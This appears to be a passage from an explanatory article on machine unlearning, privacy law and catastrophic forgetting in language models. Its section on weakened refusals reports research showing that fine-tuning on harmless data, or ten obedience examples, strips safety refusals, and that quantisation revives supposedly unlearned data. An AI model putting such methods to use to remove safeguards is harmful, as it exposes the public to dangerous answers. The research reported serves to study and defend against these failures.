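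In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed to retrain after deleting data. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. If a million corrections are split evenly into 20 shards, only one model trains on any given correction. Deleting that correction means retraining the model on the other 49,999 in its shard, about a twentieth of the data.

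Dividing shards into slices further reduces the amount of retraining. Suppose the developer divides each shard into ten slices of 5,000 corrections, trains on them in turn and saves a checkpoint after each. If the letter is in the seventh slice, training can restart from the checkpoint saved after the sixth. That leaves 19,999 corrections to retrain on, or about 2% of the original million.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty requests that fall on shards at random will affect, on average,

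20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8 shards,

so the developer has to retrain on about 640,000 corrections even when handling all the requests together. A hundred requests affect nearly every shard. Putting each user's data in one shard helps with people who ask for everything to go, but then the developer needs a record of which user is in which shard. Unlinking chats from accounts removes the simplest way to keep one.

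SISA also makes the product worse or more expensive. With 20 shards, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and a chatbot would have to run all 20 models for every token and average their probabilities. A developer could instead train one adapter per shard on a shared base model and merge the adapters. Deletion stays exact only if the developer never trains the merged model further.

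### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning is an attempt to remove the letter's effect from the current model without retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, is fine-tuning in reverse. Each step makes the model less likely to produce the letter, but too many steps ruin the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as the letter becomes less probable. Let r be the letter's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The strength of the push, compared with gradient ascent, is

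2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. With β = 1, the strength is 1 at the start, 0.67 once the letter is half as probable as before, and 0.18 once it is a tenth as probable.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that methods like these cannot reliably give the same result as retraining. They trained five models of about 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order but put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals, which they had picked as test material.

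Versions of the same model diverged within a few steps. They should have ended up behaving alike, because retraining without the refusals would have taken each version through the same three stages in the same order. For two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the model had learned the refusals.

The paper also has a proof for a much simpler case, a linear model trained on two datasets in either order. The two versions start with slightly different weights, and gradient ascent widens the difference exponentially. For example, a gap that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as wide after 50 steps. At most one version can then match the retrained model. The proof does not cover language models, SISA, or methods that also use the data the model is supposed to keep.

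Recently learned material was usually the hardest to remove. The refusals lost the least probability when the model had learned them last in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, by the paper's figures (14 according to its text). In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered their average log-probability by 14.9 when they were learned first and by 2.9 when they were learned last. A developer who receives a deletion request just after an update would probably do better to return to the previous checkpoint and repeat the update without the data the user wants deleted.

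### Testing whether the data is gone

The strictest test of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. Yu and colleagues average the squared difference between the two models' predictions on a set of test questions, and count unlearning as successful if the result is below a chosen limit. Few developers can run this test, because it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. They usually check instead whether the model still produces the deleted material and whether its other abilities have declined.

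A model can pass such a check by avoiding one wording. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of each unsafe answer, in six orders, and then made it unlearn one. In four of the six orders, the other phrasing remained probable. Such a model might no longer write "your appointment is on 3 April" but still answer correctly when someone asks which day Mrs Adeyemi is coming in.

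In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the removed material returns. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. The models had learned these facts during pretraining, and Deeb and Roger suspect that material learned later, as user corrections are, may be easier to remove permanently.

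Unlearned knowledge can return even without further training. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that also protect general ability left models with an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed each weight so little that rounding cancelled much of the change.

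Neither figure predicts how often a deleted letter would return in a commercial assistant. Deeb and Roger's training contained related private facts, which the assistant's next update probably would not. Zhang and Mireshghallah did find that training on harmless facts made old email addresses easier to recover, but nobody had first tried to make the model unlearn those addresses.

### When later updates build on the deleted data

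In a system that learns from its users, each checkpoint usually starts from the one before. Suppose the clinic's letter entered the tenth weekly update and Mrs Adeyemi asks for its deletion after the fiftieth. Removing the letter from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from the fifty-first update, which starts from weights the letter helped to shape. Exact deletion means going back to the ninth checkpoint and repeating 41 updates without the letter. A shorter update cycle would leave more updates to repeat over the same period, and Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce as many as 144 checkpoints in a month.

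Repeating those updates does not fully recreate a history without the letter, because after the tenth update users were reacting to answers from models that had trained on it. If one of those models wrote Mrs Adeyemi's name in someone else's chat and that user submitted feedback, the name may have re-entered the training data through a different account. Cursor could not reuse old feedback on a new checkpoint, because its method requires suggestions from the current weights.

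SISA does not solve this, because the isolation between shards ends once a later update trains the combined model. It is more practical to restart regularly from a base model that has never trained on user feedback, using only the data that nobody has asked to delete. The developer can then give a date by which deleted material will be gone from the current model. The developer must also destroy older checkpoints kept for rollback, or at least never put them back into service.

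### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, gives people a right to erasure in Article 17. A company must erase personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs the data, the person withdraws the consent it relied on, or it used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims and some research. The company normally has one month to respond to a request.

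Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Google relies on consent for some features, such as training on audio recordings, but on "legitimate interests" for using chats to improve its models. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows companies to use data on this ground if they have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. IAPP reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts that developers can train models on this ground if they meet all three conditions.

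Training on the clinic's letter would be hard to justify under the second and third steps, because a developer can teach a model to put the day first using letters with the names removed, and Mrs Adeyemi would not expect a software company to train on her appointment. If the letter also reveals something about her health, Article 9 prohibits using that data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.

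The right to erasure extends to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. OpenAI argues that its models do not store copies of their training data, and that training only adjusts numbers. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority similarly argued that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to a service's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. This argument has some force, since nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular person's record, and for most people in the training data there may be nothing to recover.

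The reply is that how a model stores data does not matter if someone can get the data back out. Pappu and colleagues' fine-tuned model wrote out personal file paths in half of its completions, so its weights contained the paths in some form. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the claim that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case. According to Global Relay's summary, *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people whose data went into it or extract their data through queries.

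Under the EDPB's opinion, whether a model's weights count as anonymous depends on the evidence. A developer could support a claim of anonymity with extraction tests or a strong differential privacy guarantee, but the result for one checkpoint would not show that the next is anonymous. Training the model to refuse requests for personal details would be weaker evidence, especially if outsiders could download the weights and train the refusals away. The EDPB says regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion is not binding in Britain.

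King and colleagues count three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a company delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it. The first, settled in 2021, involved Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept customers' photos after they closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2022 the FTC settled with the company formerly called Weight Watchers over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. The third case, in 2023, concerned facial recognition in Rite Aid's pharmacies.

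The FTC based its orders on how the companies had obtained or used the data, so it did not have to prove that anyone could extract a photo or a child's record from these models. Arguing that weights are only numbers would not have been a defence. However, all three cases ended in settlements and involved specialised systems that the companies could discard without closing their main business. As of 2025, King and colleagues knew of no FTC action against a large language model developer for violating privacy.

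## Why new training erases earlier abilities

A model uses the same weights for everything it learns. This is why a developer often can't remove one letter from a trained model, and why an update on a few hundred letters can damage abilities it was not meant to affect. When training adjusts those weights to suit new examples, it can make the model worse at old ones. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

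### Interference between two tasks

A model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), is enough to show how this happens. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the right answer is 0. With weights (1, 0), the model solves task A exactly but predicts 0.6 for task B.

Now the developer trains on task B alone. Each step moves the weights along the line of B's input, because that reduces the error fastest, and training stops when the error is gone:

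w = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

The prediction for B is now 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, which is correct. The prediction for A has dropped from 1 to 0.64, even though the training used no examples from A.

The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. To measure the overlap, we multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results, which gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Training lowered B's prediction by 0.6, so it lowered A's by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If B's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and training on B would not have changed A's prediction.

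The model could have learned B without losing A, because the weights (1, −0.75) solve both tasks, giving 1 for A and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for B. Training on B alone doesn't reach these weights because it stops at the nearest weights that solve B, which are 0.6 from the starting point, while (1, −0.75) is 0.75 away. It goes no further because B's error doesn't measure performance on A. Alternating between training on A and B would lead to the shared solution.

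A shared solution exists only if the model has enough weights. If we add a task C with input (0, 1) and answer 1, no pair of weights can solve all three tasks, because C requires w₂ to be 1 and the other two require it to be −0.75. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments that a model can learn new material without forgetting, but only if it has enough capacity. Most of those experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

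Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small neural network on sums that included a one, then only on sums that included a two, and it lost most of what it had learned about the first set.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to write letters, then to translate, then to use spreadsheets, and tests it on all three tasks after each update. The scores in this example are invented.

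| Tested after training on | Letters | Translation | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Translation | 85 | 75 | 35 |
| Spreadsheets | 70 | 60 | 90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the final scores, here (70 + 60 + 90)/3 ≈ 73.3.

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's score on each earlier task, from just after training on that task to the end of all training. Here it is ((70 − 80) + (60 − 75))/2 = −12.5. A negative value means later training lowered the earlier scores on average, and a positive value means it raised them.

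Researchers usually measure forgetting as Fallah and colleagues did, by the drop from the best earlier score. For letters the best score was 85, so forgetting is ((85 − 70) + (75 − 60))/2 = 15. This is larger than the loss in backward transfer because training on translation raised the letters score from 80 to 85 before it fell to 70, and backward transfer does not count that gain.

The average alone can be misleading. The average across all three tasks rose from 65 after the second update to 73.3 after the third, even though the assistant got worse at two of them.

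A score on a single test can hide losses in the same way. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They also correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. With four options, a model that gets 20% of questions wrong would have guessed about another 6.7% correctly. If its score falls to 70%, chance alone will turn about 0.067 × 0.30 = 2% of all questions from right to wrong. A raw loss of 10% would therefore mean a real loss of about 8%. The paper's worked example gives about 6%, which does not follow from its formula.

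### Evidence from language models

TRACE, a benchmark published in 2023, trains a language model on eight tasks in turn, including specialised questions, code completion and mathematics. In the paper's experiments, this training could seriously damage the general abilities of models already trained as assistants.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used three of these tasks to test models small enough to run on a laptop. They trained one LoRA adapter per model, using 500 examples and only about 31 weight updates for each task. The models learned first to judge whether central bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, then to answer school science questions, and finally to solve arithmetic problems.

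| Model | Average score before training | After all three updates | Backward transfer | After the same updates in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points | 50.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points | 56.5% |

Gemma's score on the central bank statements rose from 22.0% to 54.7% with the first update, then fell to 31.0% after training on science questions. Qwen went through the same training and ended with better scores on the earlier tasks, so a developer can't assume that an update safe for one model will be safe for another. The study covers only three tasks, and the researchers did not adjust the training settings for each model.

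Training on arithmetic made all three models in this experiment worse at arithmetic, so this loss did not come from interference by another task. Llama's score, for example, fell from 44.0% to 24.3%. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped working through the steps, though the paper does not test this explanation.

Paula and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from its original version on a fixed set of questions. Gemma moved furthest, with an average KL divergence of 8.0, compared with 3.8 for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Larger divergences tended to accompany lower accuracy when the models trained in the original order (correlation −0.85), but only weakly in the reverse order (−0.29).

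An assistant can also get worse when all its training data comes from one person. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, gave each of 100 researchers a personal adapter for a model of 4 billion weights and tested how well it wrote abstracts in that researcher's style. They divided each person's writing into five periods and updated the adapter after each one. One method kept training on everything the person had written so far. Its score, which measures how many words the output shares with the real abstract, fell from 0.319 in the first period after the start to 0.282 in the fourth, when the untrained model scored 0.298. Adapters trained only on the current period's writing stayed at 0.318.

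This is weak evidence of forgetting, because Kim and Kim scored each period on new texts from that period and never retested on the old ones. Every update also trained the failing adapter on the early texts, so it may have fitted them too closely. On a second task, writing product reviews, the same method finished slightly above the untrained model.

Much larger models also lose abilities, though often not the ones that developers test first. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with between 4 and 80 billion weights on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 existing benchmarks. An 80-billion-weight Qwen model trained on legal data scored about the same as before on tests of general knowledge (up 0.4%) and instruction-following (up 0.7%), but the measure of how well its abilities held up in other languages fell by 16.4%. If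 the clinic's developer checked only knowledge and instruction-following, it would release this model without knowing that it might work less well for patients who write in Polish.

Thede and colleagues count any harmful change as forgetting, including changes in how long or how cautious the answers are, though they acknowledge that some of these changes suit particular uses. Supervised fine-tuning consistently did the most damage, while DPO did less and could restore part of what fine-tuning had removed.

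Overall, Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning had suggested. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the versions they had been trained from. Instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, and improved mathematics. Training on worked reasoning caused similar forgetting and brought larger gains. One model specialised in mathematics, however, forgot a good deal in many subjects.

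The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of training. Most of Harmon and colleagues' models were finished products, whose developers had good reason to choose data and settings that preserved general abilities. Their comparison also covers one stage of training at a time, whereas experiments like TRACE put a model through a series of narrow updates with no protection against forgetting. A service that trains every week on its users' corrections could resemble either, depending on how varied the corrections are and what other data the developer mixes in.

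It is also unclear whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that they forgot less after instruction tuning and after further training on code or mathematics, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between size and forgetting. The results may differ because Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model. Commercial developers usually adjust these settings to the model's size.

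### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model can fail a test on material that its weights still contain. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using facts about invented people so that they could control exactly what the model had learned. The model first trained on statements about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and learned to answer questions about them. It then trained on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

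Zheng and colleagues then gave the model a relearning test, like those researchers use to check unlearning. They retrained it briefly on half of the original questions, and it got nearly all of the other half right. Even after the full course of training on the new people, the retraining brought its accuracy back to 96%, so the model must have kept most of the answers. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still holds the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

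In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how new training can hide old facts. They taught a model facts about two groups of invented people. The correct answers for group A all came from one list (of towns, for example) and those for group B from another. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although nobody from group A appeared in the new training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing first.

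The collapse is the two-weight example on a larger scale. Questions about people's home towns look much alike to the network, so their internal representations overlap, as the inputs of tasks A and B did. At first, nearly every new example pushes the network towards the towns on B's list. Because of the overlap, this shifts the representation of every question about a home town in the same direction, by

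shift per step ≈ α × (average error on the new examples) × (size of the step),

where α is the overlap between questions. The model now names towns from B's list for people in group A. But moving all the representations together barely changes the differences between them, and those differences are what link each person to the right town. In a simplified version of the network, most of group A's questions still ranked the correct answer first among those on A's list, even at the lowest point.

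The recovery happens because networks of this kind rescale their internal representations to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for details about individuals. Once the model has learned details about the new people, the shift makes them harder to use, so training reduces it and the answers for group A return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end, which subtracting the shared shift does not undo.

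Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on real facts it already knew. Its recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but never recovered on its own when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers. The researchers then removed the strongest pattern from the changes that training had made to each table of weights. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size restored none. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from a shift that training had never reversed.

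They suggest that the shift persists when the new examples share a feature that helps predict the answers. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful, but an invented person's name doesn't help predict their employer. Corrections to clinic letters resemble the product examples, because wording typical of a British surgery helps predict that the day comes first. If the same mechanism applies, further training on such letters would not restore month-first dates for American users. This prediction extrapolates from one pretrained model and one kind of knowledge, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

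Continued fine-tuning can also erode knowledge that a model retains but no longer shows in its behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences that followed an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped following those rules, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A developer who notices a loss after one update may be able to reverse it with a few examples, but after many more updates there may be less left to recover.

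### Weakened refusals

Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and a batch of corrected clinic letters contains no examples of such refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intended it.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in two open models released in 2024. They fine-tuned each on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content, then counted how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

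| Model and training | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before, after 100 and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

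The largest losses come from harsh training. One Llama model fell almost to the level of guessing on MMLU and would fail any sensible release test, and even the version trained on 100 examples lost nearly 14 points. The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying for a deployed assistant. It lost only about three points on MMLU, which a developer might accept, but its unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

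In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a comparatively modest weakening after training on ordinary harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial weakening in two models after adapter training on school mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful material. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model, the amount of data and the strength of the training, so no single figure describes the risk.

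Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a minority of harmless examples push the weights in a direction that opposes safety training and so overwrite it. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. The Llama model trained on them still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for a model trained on a random 100. Selecting examples this way reduced the damage, but not enough for a developer to rely on it to preserve refusals.

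Guo and colleagues argue instead that training on harmless data leaves the model's ability to recognise a harmful request largely intact but disrupts the last stage of processing, which turns that recognition into a refusal. They therefore see refusals as overridden rather than forgotten. In the fine-tuned Llama model they examined, the signal for refusing still grew stronger towards the final layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher.

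They also copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing at the first word of the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks about where the damage occurred. A language model computes its next word almost directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

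The speed of recovery supports their view better. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusing harmful requests were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, it took 50. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in an older Llama model. Ten training examples designed to make it obedient reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusals raised it to about 99%. Ten examples are too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous.

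They might be enough, however, to teach the model to refuse almost everything, which would also produce 0% unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues report that scores for general knowledge and reading stayed mostly stable after the repair, but these tests don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

Guo and colleagues also made the model begin its answer with an apology, without changing any weights. This reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model that had received a small amount of extra safety training before the harmless examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one that had received much more. They take this as a sign that the knowledge survived. But a refusal is the most natural continuation of "I'm sorry", so part of the reduction may come from the apology itself rather than from surviving knowledge.

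The two explanations may apply at different stages. After 100 examples, refusals had dropped much further than general knowledge, which suggests that the damage was specific to refusing. After training all the weights on 5,000 examples, knowledge had also fallen sharply, which Guo and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. Using an adapter delayed the loss of refusals but did not reliably prevent it.

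Palit and colleagues' model recovered some hidden facts as training continued, but the refusals in Guo and colleagues' fully trained models did not return by themselves. After 5,000 examples, those models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of harmful requests. An overridden refusal is as dangerous to the public as a forgotten one until the developer notices and repairs it.

How far this applies to the largest current assistants is uncertain. Guo and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion weights, mainly with safety training based on supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They leave open whether much larger models, or models that learned to refuse through RLHF, lose their refusals as easily.

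## Methods that limit forgetting

A few examples can restore lost refusals, but only after the developer notices the loss. Other methods try to prevent the loss during the update, either by adjusting the training data or by restricting how the model's weights can change.

### Replay

In replay, the developer keeps a store of earlier training examples and fills part of every batch from it. A batch of corrected clinic letters, for example, might also contain French text, arithmetic problems and refusals of dangerous requests.

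In the two-weight model, training on task B alone stopped at (0.64, −0.48), short of the shared solution (1, −0.75). If the developer instead alternates between the tasks, removing B's error and then A's, the weights reach (1, −0.48) after one round, (1, −0.65) after two and (1, −0.72) after three. Each round removes 64% of the remaining distance to the shared solution.

If replay fills half of each batch with old material, training on the same number of corrections takes about twice the computation. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the material to rehearse keeps growing as a model gains experience, and that the many rounds of training current models go through make it hard to choose what to rehearse. Replay also protects only what the stored material covers, so a model may forget when to refuse if that material contains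 no refusals.

Reusing old conversations can also make reinforcement learning unstable. Fallah and colleagues' system keeps recent conversations to train on each one several times. With one training method, results improved as the researchers raised the age limit for stored conversations to 25 updates, but a limit of 50 led to collapse. By then the model had changed so much that it might no longer write the stored answers, which makes the calculated weight changes unreliable. Supervised fine-tuning on old examples avoids this problem because it doesn't matter which weights produced the answers.

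### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, lets the model train on new examples alone but penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Training minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fₖ (wₖ − wₖ*)²,

where wₖ* is the value of weight k after the old task, Fₖ is that weight's importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Fₖ, the developer runs examples of the old task through the model and measures how quickly the log-probability of each answer changes as weight k changes. Fₖ is the average of the squares of these rates, known as the diagonal of the Fisher information.

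In the two-weight model, Fₖ is the square of the old task's k-th input, assuming that task's errors have a variance of 1. Task A's input is (1, 0), so the first weight has an importance of 1 and the second has an importance of 0. The penalty keeps the first weight near 1, while the second can move freely to remove task B's error. Training therefore ends at (1, −0.75) for any positive λ, without using any examples from task A.

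EWC fails if the model learns the same two tasks in the opposite order. Suppose it starts at (0, 0), which solves B, and then learns A. B's input was (0.6, 0.8), so the importances are 0.36 and 0.64. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.74, 0), which solves neither task. The model predicts 0.74 for A instead of 1, and 0.44 for B instead of 0. Reaching the shared solution, (1, −0.75), requires changing both weights so that their effects on B cancel out, but EWC penalises each weight separately. Replay reaches this solution in either order.

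A penalty that accounted for such combinations would need a number for every pair of weights, which is impossible for a large model. Even the simple version stores two extra numbers per weight, or 16 billion for a model of 8 billion weights. The developer needs the old examples to calculate the importances, but can then delete them.

### Adapters and separate modules

A developer can also keep the old weights fixed and store new learning elsewhere. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method that removes a network's less useful connections after each task, freezes the weights the task still needs and trains the next task on the rest. The spare capacity eventually runs out, though, as it did when the two-weight model had to learn a third task.

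Adapters avoid this limit by adding weights. If the assistant has one adapter for letters and another for spreadsheets, training the second can't damage the first. The software then has to choose the right adapter for each request, and what the assistant learns about letters doesn't help it with spreadsheets.

Training a single adapter on one task after another removes this protection. When Paula and colleagues trained Gemma this way, it lost much of what it had just learned. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned models but also learn less, and argue that small adapters limit how much new knowledge a model can hold.

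### Training on the model's own answers

In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from elsewhere, such as the receptionist's corrected letter.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward based only on success or failure, and no KL penalty. Because gentler training reduces both forgetting and learning, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks for the language model and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

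Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing earlier abilities, and the loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one close to the original model. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes "04/03" in 50% of letters, "03/04" in 20% and "3 April" in 30%, and the clinic accepts the last two. Reinforcement learning that rewards both can remove "04/03" and keep the other two in their old proportions, at 40% and 60%. The KL divergence from the old model is then

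0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69.

If every corrected letter uses "03/04", supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of that form towards 100% and the divergence towards ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Both models satisfy the clinic, but the second has changed more than necessary.

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They tested the claim on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They trained it to distinguish even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the same parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence, measured from the old model to the new one, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Weight changes, scaled by Fisher importance as in EWC, explained 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

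They also calculated which labels would let the small network solve the new task with the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm, at least in this network. They could calculate these labels only because the task was so simple.

### Replications and objections

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table gives their results for the two largest models, in percentage points. The losses are averages over tasks the model did not train on, including two safety tests. Negative losses are small improvements.

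| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on new task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
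| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

High learning rates explain part of the forgetting seen in supervised training. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, the models forgot less but scored lower on the new task.

To find the cause, they removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. This made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so they credit the on-policy data. An approximation that needs less compute worked nearly as well. At the start of each pass through the data, the model wrote new answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones. This caused little or no forgetting, whereas using only answers from the original model still caused a lot.

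Chen and colleagues found, however, that divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) also judge divergence an incomplete predictor in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal processing of a model with 3 billion weights than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

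Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier studies used old or narrow tests, including datasets the models may have seen before. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which takes both images and text as input, on five recent tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts.

| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score after all five |
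|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, the method in the earlier studies | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a newer variant | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning without the remedy still lost up to 14 points, which suggests that it is not immune to forgetting. However, it lost less than supervised fine-tuning, as the earlier studies also found.

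Luo and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty for measuring divergence on the new task, when forgetting happens on old ones. An assistant training on clinic letters might stay close to its old behaviour on letters while its French changes a great deal. They prove that the loss on an old task can be at most

B × √(H × KL / 2),

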